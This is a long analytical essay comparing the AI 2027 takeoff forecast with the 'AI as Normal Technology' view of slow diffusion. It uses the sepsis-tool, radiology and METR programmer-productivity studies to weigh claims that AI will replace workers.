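The speed-up of 5 is much smaller than the speed-up in coding, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. The two forecasters listed ways such fast programming could help. A company could point all its computing power at one urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing on bugs (1.2 to 2) and design more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5). They then multiplied by 0.8 to 1 because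 identical copies of an AI share blind spots. The product is about 5.8, and they settled on 5.

For the superhuman AI researcher, a similar list gave a speed-up of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high. They put more trust in estimates from surveys. People who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed, from two informal polls, that this would cut their productivity to 22 percent, leaving a speed-up of about 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplied that by 3, and making them all as good as the best researcher multiplied it by another 2.5. A deduction for blind spots brought the result down to 26. A separate estimate, from a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, was 24.

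The jump from 25 to 250 depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if everyone's taste matched the company's best instead of its median. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 3.25 times. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which gives the tenfold increase.

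These numbers explain how the scenario fits decades of research into a few months. Suppose that a gap would take people H years, and that the speed-up grows exponentially from a to b as the work gets done. The gap then takes T calendar years:

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, H is 19 and the speed-up rises from 25 (a) to 250 (b), so T is 0.3 years, or less than four months. For the last step, H is 95 and the speed-up rises from 250 to 2,000, so T is 0.16 years, or about two months. Both results agree with the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

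Both medians are very uncertain. The 80 percent range for the 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380, and for the 95 years it runs from 2.4 to a million. The estimates depend heavily on r, the number of times the value of the AI's research work doubles when total research effort doubles. Successive rounds of improvement come faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r is about 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model they borrowed from, used 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 once computing power and data limit research.

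Since December 2025 the forecast has carried a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The disclaimer is fair, since the model is based partly on input from eight friends. But all the assumptions are public, so a critic can change one and see how the dates shift. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, which examines the scenario in detail, still calls it the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise.

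### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their model from research on how earlier inventions spread. They argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people use it, and that a company's progress in the laboratory is only the start of the process. Narayanan divided this process into four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
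|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of whether users do better work | Reliability and unusual cases |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

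The limit on invention is the least obvious, because the volume of AI research doubles in under two years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new ideas replace old ones at that pace. They note that the field sidelined neural networks for decades, and they cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas are less likely to break through in fields that publish more papers.

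At the product stage, developers have to turn a model that can do a task into a tool that does it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. DeepMind's program AlphaZero took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can drive in more places and bring back better data, but that loop took more than two decades because a mistake on a real street can kill someone. Cars also meet a great many unusual situations, another reason that the magazine Prospect cites from their work.

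Early adoption of AI is limited by how quickly people change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The adaptation stage is the slowest, and here they draw on the economist Paul David's history of electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, yet electricity did little for productivity for about 40 years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners gained very little by just replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor and they could arrange the factory to suit the flow of work, which also meant changing how they hired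 and trained people. In a follow-up essay from September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that change may stall altogether. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though its drawbacks are obvious.

Electrification is a good example of how long adaptation can take, but part of the delay probably came from waiting for old factory buildings to wear out, which takes decades. AI adoption might avoid that part of the delay because software doesn't last as long.

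### The hospital sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-documented example of a gap between test results and performance in use is a tool that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down organs within hours. One in three people who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to official figures quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and treatment works best early, when the signs are hardest to read. Epic, which makes hospital record software, built the tool to estimate risk from each patient's records. It looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, Narayanan and Kapoor write, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

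Those results come from Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who in 2021 checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of them. The tool raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false, and the tool missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Epic had reported that the tool would rank a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. In Michigan it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

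This is strong evidence that an internal test can badly overstate how well a product works. It is much weaker evidence that adoption is slow, and may even be evidence against that, because hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when Wong's team tested it. Safety worries did not stop them from adopting it, although Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that they would.

A better tool would not have been enough by itself. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, followed the development of a different sepsis tool in a hospital emergency department and argued that hype about AI distracts people from the mundane work that determines whether a technology comes into regular use. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins later studied Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University's hospital. Nurses there monitored the risk scores and phoned emergency doctors about patients who seemed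 to be in danger, so they had to learn how to give unsolicited information to busy doctors. A test of the tool's accuracy would not have measured this work.

### The remaining tenth

A simple calculation brings out the central disagreement. Suppose that a process takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other ten stay as they are, and the whole process takes 10.9 days. It runs about nine times faster, since 100 / 10.9 is 9.2. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

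1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The unchanged tenth of the work now takes up 92 percent of the time, so a faster AI would hardly help. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the overall speed-up in this example above tenfold.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this objection underestimates AI in two ways. First, they expect the remaining tenth to shrink too, for instance as AI-generated data replaces much of the data that is slow to gather from people. If AI also did nine of the ten remaining days of work 100 times faster, the process would take about two days and run 50 times faster. Second, they think a good enough AI would change which work people do. If it chose experiments that were each three times as valuable, the company would need only a third as many, and a ninefold speed-up would become 27-fold without any single experiment running faster.

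Narayanan and Kapoor think that in the most important processes the remaining tenth consists of contact with the world, which nobody can speed up much. A drug trial that follows patients for five years, for example, can't finish sooner. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and they argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the real bottlenecks are elsewhere, often in regulation.

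The argument about better choices also applies to medicine. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could raise the success rate to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. But each drug would still have to go through its trial, so the first patients would wait about as long as before. Better choices increase a process's output but do little to shorten each attempt. This limit matters less to an AI company than to a hospital, because the company can often test an idea on its own computers in hours or days. AI 2027 is therefore most convincing about AI research, and AI as Normal Technology is most convincing about slower processes such as drug trials.

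The *AI 2027* scenario also includes bottlenecks. In June 2027, OpenBrain's AI improves algorithms ten times faster, but total progress is only about five times faster because half of normal progress comes from adding computing power, and that half doesn't speed up. In September, 300,000 copies of the AI think about 50 times faster than people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold because the company lacks the computing power to run more experiments.

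The two models disagree about what happens once AI is used outside the company that built it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in the summer of 2025, suggests that a company with superintelligence could also use it on bottlenecks outside the company, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so improving its technical design cannot remove them. They are surely right about a limit such as a five-year trial, but their argument is weaker for rules and permissions, which persuasive people have often changed.

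### How fast people take up AI

The AI Futures Project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users. A sepsis tool needs meetings, a budget, technicians and training before a hospital can turn it on, while a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Alexander, a doctor, found the figure believable from his own experience. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. The group thinks people can fit a language model into their work as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal, because the model is so general and in some ways so like a person.

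Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a tool is different from diffusion, and that surveys often count trivial uses. Most doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users turned to them on any given day.

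The figures of 76 and 12 percent could both be roughly true, since "clinical decisions" is a much wider category than a second opinion on a diagnosis, and doctors may use AI often for small things. Neither survey measured how often AI changed what a doctor did, which is the figure the argument depends on.

On self-driving cars, the AI Futures Project replied that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If people can learn that quickly, driving does not inherently take two decades to learn. The delay shows only that the software needed far more practice than a person does, and a system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would not need 20 years of road data. This is a good answer on how long learning takes, but the teenager also takes a test, carries insurance and drives under traffic law, and society spent decades building these systems around human drivers.

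The most important adopters of AI in *AI 2027* are the AI companies themselves, followed by government and the military, so the scenario doesn't depend on hospitals or law firms adopting it quickly. AI companies know the technology better than anyone and face little regulation, so the usual barriers to diffusion barely apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from hospitals and factories has little bearing on this part of the scenario.

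Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a reader can accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about safety. They think people can keep AI under control through monitoring, audits and ordinary security, without solving alignment or making any scientific breakthrough. To stop phishing, for example, they would rely more on email filters than on models that refuse to write the emails. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls help while AI is near human level, but doubts that they would work on much smarter AI. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* also disputes that control needs no breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

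### Grading the forecast

Kokotajlo's team included numerical predictions in the scenario so that people could check it later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked it in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They scored each measure by its pace relative to the prediction, so 50 percent means that the same progress takes twice as long as predicted. Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. With more data, they revised this to about 75 percent in July 2026.

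Progress was surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, was almost exactly on pace in the version that requires 80 percent success. Measured against the curve that the team originally published, which contained an error, it was at 66 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one that personal-assistant agents would have difficulty attracting many users.

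At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the explosive phase it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75 percent gives a range from about August 2027 to late 2028. Both ranges assume that computing power and staff keep growing as before, which the team does not expect. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already moved the forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years.

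The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged the grades. Taking each prediction separately instead of by category would have given a median of 84 percent in February, but they chose a lower figure and published the spreadsheet. A forecast of rapid change has done well by the standards of technology forecasting if actual progress is two thirds or three quarters as fast as predicted, and a much slower forecast would have been less accurate.

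The grading cannot test the feedback loop. AI was doing little research on its own in 2025, so the predictions for that year mainly cover trends that were already under way. The graded measure closest to the loop, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind the forecast, mainly because the team now thinks it had overestimated the effect in early 2025. If revenue and benchmark scores grow 75 percent as much as predicted, that is some reason to take the early steps seriously, but it is very little evidence about whether 19 years of research will fit into four months.

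### Whether the normal-technology thesis could fail

Nobody can grade Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis in the same way. They found it strange that many readers adopted their view after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep rising quickly. By the same logic, a breakthrough should not count against their view. It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the core of their thesis, that a long causal chain separates better AI from its effects on society. They describe this as a "very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological.

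*AI as Normal Technology* makes two bolder predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that chess rewards calculation, while elections involve chance that no amount of calculation can remove, and that skilled people are already close to the limit this puts on accuracy. Forecasting tournaments can test the first prediction within months, and a clear and lasting AI lead over trained teams would refute it.

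The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to fall exactly at the level of today's best humans. Anyone guessing the limit in 1980 would have named professional pundits, and trained amateurs have since beaten them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability includes human tools, so progress in AI will help people too. That may be true, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team can consult the best AI, it can always copy the AI's answer, so the AI will never win by much. The prediction is worth testing only if the team's tools stay simple, as they were in the essay's original prediction.

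Refuting the claim about diffusion would take economic evidence, so losing that test would not refute it either. If use of generative AI rose from at most 3.5 percent of working hours to half of them in five years, and productivity also rose sharply, the estimate of "decades" would plainly be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could commit to a threshold like this, but they have not. When Kokotajlo's team asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much as it did in 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to describe a scenario because, they said, people and institutions could still bring about very different futures.

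There is some evidence for their reluctance. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded to one of them. If the social effects are that much harder to predict, refusing to write a scenario for 2035 is reasonable. It doesn't follow that "decades" can go without a number. (The two groups get on well, and have since published a joint statement of what they agree on.)

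Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed what they say about recursive self-improvement. In the guide, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, although they admitted in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong and was more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) made the condition part of the main claim, arguing that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects look very different from past ones.

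This is more candid than the footnote, but it concedes a lot. Kokotajlo's team predicts just such a change, so Narayanan cannot use a framework that applies only until then to show that the team is wrong. It also isn't clear what would count as a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project says that its forecast contains none, only growth that becomes very fast, and compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but dangerously steep. Narayanan would need to say how fast growth must become before his framework stops applying.

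One claim in the keynote could still turn out false. Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone, including recursive self-improvement, will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kokotajlo's team could accept this for hospital staff in 2027 but deny it for the staff of OpenBrain, where, in their scenario, most of the humans can no longer contribute anything useful by June of that year.

### Objections to the word "normal"

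Narayanan and Kapoor say that by "normal" they did not mean ordinary or harmless, as many readers assumed. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made clear what they were arguing against. Powerful technologies such as cars and social media have always had unforeseen effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

In November 2026, the education technology writer Audrey Watters raised a more fundamental objection from the sociotechnical side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a California State University series (Watters, 2026). Watters argued that the word "normal" implies a story in which technology always moves in one direction, which people call progress. In Watters's view, those who predict doom and those who promise abundance both tell the public that it has no choice. Watters also objected that calling AI normal tells people to get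 used to it, when they could be asking who wants it and who gains from it.

Watters draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* traces how corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. Noble's main case was the machine tool. Engineers could automate a lathe by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back, or by having programmers in an office write instructions for it. Noble argued that managers and the Air Force favoured the office method partly because it took control away from the shop floor. People with power chose it over an alternative that might have worked, though in hindsight the result is easily called technical progress. Trist similarly found that the same coal-mining machinery could support two very different ways of organising the work.

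Some of the objection doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future and call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction. In one of his World Bank slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence. Watters admits that the reading may be ungenerous. The talk also includes a flat denial that AI works as advertised, which was hard to say without qualification by the end of 2026.

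But the objection does identify a real weakness in the four-stage model, which treats almost everything that slows AI down as a barrier or a speed limit. Suppose a school board studies an AI tutor and decides against it. In the model, this counts as slow diffusion, just as it would if the board hadn't got round to deciding. In his slides, Narayanan also advises governments to "promote diffusion", which assumes that more use is usually better. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they want institutions to shape how people use AI and that they consider many of the limits desirable, but they would still need a way to represent refusal in the model.

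## Radiologists and programmers: forecasts of replacement

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would be better at the work within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls no objections from the other researchers on stage. Ten years later, American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists.

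A forecast like Hinton's can be right about what AI can do but wrong about jobs. Software may find tumours as well as a doctor does while hospitals still need just as many doctors. Workers might also keep their jobs but find the work harder, or beginners might no longer be able to enter the field. Whether AI can do a task, whether it replaces the worker and whether it worsens the worker's position are separate questions, and a benchmark helps answer only the first.

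### How radiologists kept their jobs

Software began to match radiologists at particular tasks soon after Hinton spoke. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes later products that find hundreds of diseases and are faster and more accurate than people in benchmark tests. Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports that by February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology.

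There are many of these products, but they cover only part of a radiologist's work. Most answer one question about one type of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. Mousa also reports that a model's performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. One radiologist's software labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image.

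Doctors also behave differently when software advises them, because people who trust a tool look less carefully. In Knowable Magazine, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, imagines an AI tool that finds 95 percent of the nodules in a set of lung scans when radiologists find 90 percent. If their mistakes were independent, a radiologist would catch nine tenths of what the tool missed, and together they would miss only 0.5 percent. But in a 2004 trial, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed.

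That software was primitive, but its history shows that early test results can mislead. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising trials, Medicare (the public insurance scheme for older Americans) paid extra for its use, and by 2010 radiologists were using it to help read about 74 percent of American mammograms. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that the clinics using the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

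Meanwhile, the number of practising radiologists in the United States rose 12 percent between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, just enough to keep up with the population. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. Mousa, using a slightly lower figure for average pay, found that pay had risen 48 percent in ten years, but part of that was inflation, since consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period.

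Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. They supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach, and some carry out procedures. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that instantly, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. A hospital could then cut 36 percent of its posts, unless it did 56 percent more scans (1/0.64 = 1.56) and the radiologists' other work grew in proportion.

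When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, but doctors also ordered more of them. The number of scans per insured American rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and hospitals laid off no radiologists. Caseloads also rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and AI made some scans quicker and cheaper.

The 36 percent figure may be too low today. A commenter on Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. If a radiologist spends 90 percent of the day reading scans, perfect software would leave only a tenth of the job. Demand would have to grow tenfold to keep all such radiologists employed, so they depend much more on the rules.

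Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and so does Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Malpractice insurers commonly refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, and one sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers reason that one faulty program can harm thousands of patients, far more than one careless doctor would.

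Some hospital managers would like to change this. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could now replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues against this because the risk would pass to patients. A capability-focused reader could see the payment rule as a delay that will end once the software is good enough. On the sociotechnical view, the rule is part of how the hospital works, and somebody has to answer for a missed cancer however good the software is. Both readings fit the last ten years, because the software has not yet been good enough across the whole range of scans to seriously challenge the rule.

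Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists working with AI would become more efficient and accurate. This clarification makes much of his claim about image analysis defensible, but not his advice to stop training radiologists. A radiologist trains for five or six years after medical school. If American hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would now lack about five years' worth of new radiologists, or roughly 5,000 doctors in a profession of under 40,000.

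Radiologists' pay has risen, but so has their workload. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of scans keeps going up, the payment for each goes down and doctors burn out. Chang's software drafts the conclusions of reports, which saves close to an hour a shift. But Langlotz told Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check every detection for false ones.

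### The share of code that AI writes

Programmers have no equivalent of the Medicare rule, and AI has improved faster at their work than at almost any other. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. That October he said the 90 percent forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

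The forecast was too early for the rest of the software industry. In February 2026, about 4 percent of the changes that programmers saved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other companies sell similar agents, so AI's total share was higher, but 4 percent is far below 90 percent. In April, the chief executive of Snap, which makes Snapchat, put the AI share of the company's new code at 65 percent. Amodei seems to have predicted the direction correctly but overestimated how quickly other companies would follow Anthropic.

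At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he had already made a bolder forecast, that models might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish, according to Outlook Business' *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, ‘Agentic Engineering’ is the Future*. The creator of Claude Code said that the title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). With less than a month of 2026 left, companies still employ people under that title.

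The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of replacement. A program can be ten times longer than it needs to be, and someone still has to check whether it works. Employers care more about how long it takes to produce working software, which is harder to measure.

### METR's trials with programmers

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, ran a randomised trial on this question in early 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 programmers who maintained large, well-known open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed real jobs their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers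 then decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI for each job. The programmers did 246 jobs and were paid $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The measure was the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Their tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

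Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, including many things that nobody had written down, so the AI could add little to their knowledge and could easily make mistakes.

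The confidence interval around the 19 percent slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, so it is fairly certain that these 16 people were slowed down, but unclear by how much. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to beginners, small new projects or later models. The gap between belief and measurement probably matters more than the slowdown, because it casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

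METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 programmers who took part, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The METR (2026) update in February estimated that AI cut the time of the original ten by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. It estimated a 4 percent cut for the 47 newcomers, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase, so both intervals include zero.

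METR doesn't trust these estimates, because programmers had begun to refuse to work without AI. Some would not join the trial, which now paid only $50 an hour. Of those who joined, between 30 and 50 percent held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the others. AI cuts the total time by 25 percent, to 7.5 hours. If the programmer withholds three of the five jobs that AI speeds up from the trial, the remaining seven take six hours instead of seven, and the measured cut is only 14 percent. The real effect was therefore probably larger than METR measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up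 of 6 percent overall, and 12 percent on the jobs where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. These figures can differ because people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as making an interactive chart of their data. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR (2026) could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

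The trials are unlikely to be a good guide to late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since the trials were run. It's reasonable to think that AI now makes most programmers faster, but by less on average than they believe. METR can no longer easily measure the gain, because a trial needs a comparison group that works without AI, and few good programmers will agree to join one.

### The argument that software engineers will stay

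In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published in June, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply their theory of slow diffusion to software engineering. They chose the profession as a hard case for the theory because coding agents are very capable and regulation does little to limit their use. They argue that if AI does not cause mass layoffs of software engineers, most other professions should be even safer.

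Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into three layers, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer, but that was often the smallest of the three. Studies before the arrival of coding agents found that programmers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. A study of 100,000 programmers on GitHub found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases of finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that people are still the bottleneck in the first and last layers.

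They also examine three companies whose layoffs the press had linked to AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder gave AI as the reason. But the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 after an activist investor demanded savings. Intuit cut 3,000, and its chief executive denied that the cuts were related to AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent because of AI they had put to use.

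New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if technology is a cause. By late May 2026 one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This is weak evidence that technology rarely causes layoffs, since companies may have reasons to leave the box empty. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain that the absence of layoffs is a poor test of whether technology is replacing workers. Firing people is expensive, and an employer can get the same result by not replacing those who leave. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the employer replaces half of them, the team shrinks by almost a quarter in five years without any layoffs.

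Total employment is a better test. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found that the number of software jobs was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would expect without AI. The study leaves out self-employed people, so it would miss any programmers who started their own businesses. But growth that is three points slower adds up to a shortfall of about 14 percent over five years, which is consistent with AI doing work that companies would once have hired people to do.

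Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to create more demand for engineers. This depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call its elasticity, ε. Suppose AI lets each engineer produce A times as much, and the price of software falls in proportion. Demand then rises by a factor of A^ε, and the number of engineers that companies need changes by a factor of

A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

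If productivity doubles, companies need 41 percent more engineers when ε is 1.5 and 29 percent fewer when it is 0.5. The history of computing suggests a high value, since the amount of software has grown a millionfold and the number of programmers has grown with it. The GitHub study suggests a low value for mobile apps, because people did not use the apps in its sample any more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that consumers have limited attention, and they expect the growth to come from software for businesses.

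Amodei had sketched the best reply to the sandwich argument in the same talk as his forecast about code. He said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure, and that for a while this would make them more productive. Eventually, he said, AI would take over those tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the outer layers remain unautomated for reasons other than a lack of capability. But one reason they give for why teams must check their code is that "today's AI is so unreliable", and better models could remove that limit on capability.

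They also argue that when AI learns to make one kind of decision, people move up to harder ones, and that software is always getting more complex. This may be true, but there may still not be enough harder decisions for everyone. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who supervises while the machine does the heavy lifting. But one crane operator can lift as much as a whole gang of labourers, so the comparison supports forecasts of replacement at least as well.

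The GitHub figures are also consistent with a larger gain in output. The 30 percent figure could be too low, because a count of releases misses improvements within each release. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from a similar eightfold rise in code at Anthropic and inferred that coding agents had at least doubled its researchers' output. Some METR colleagues disagree, and the estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

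Narayanan and Kapoor say that even if the technical barriers disappeared, society could still choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms. Medicare's payment rule shows that this can work. This is a good argument for a policy, but it supports only the claim that AI need not replace workers, while their title says it "won't". They also chose software as their test case because it has so few rules of this kind. Their evidence is persuasive against the claim that AI has already caused mass layoffs, but it is much less informative about 2030.

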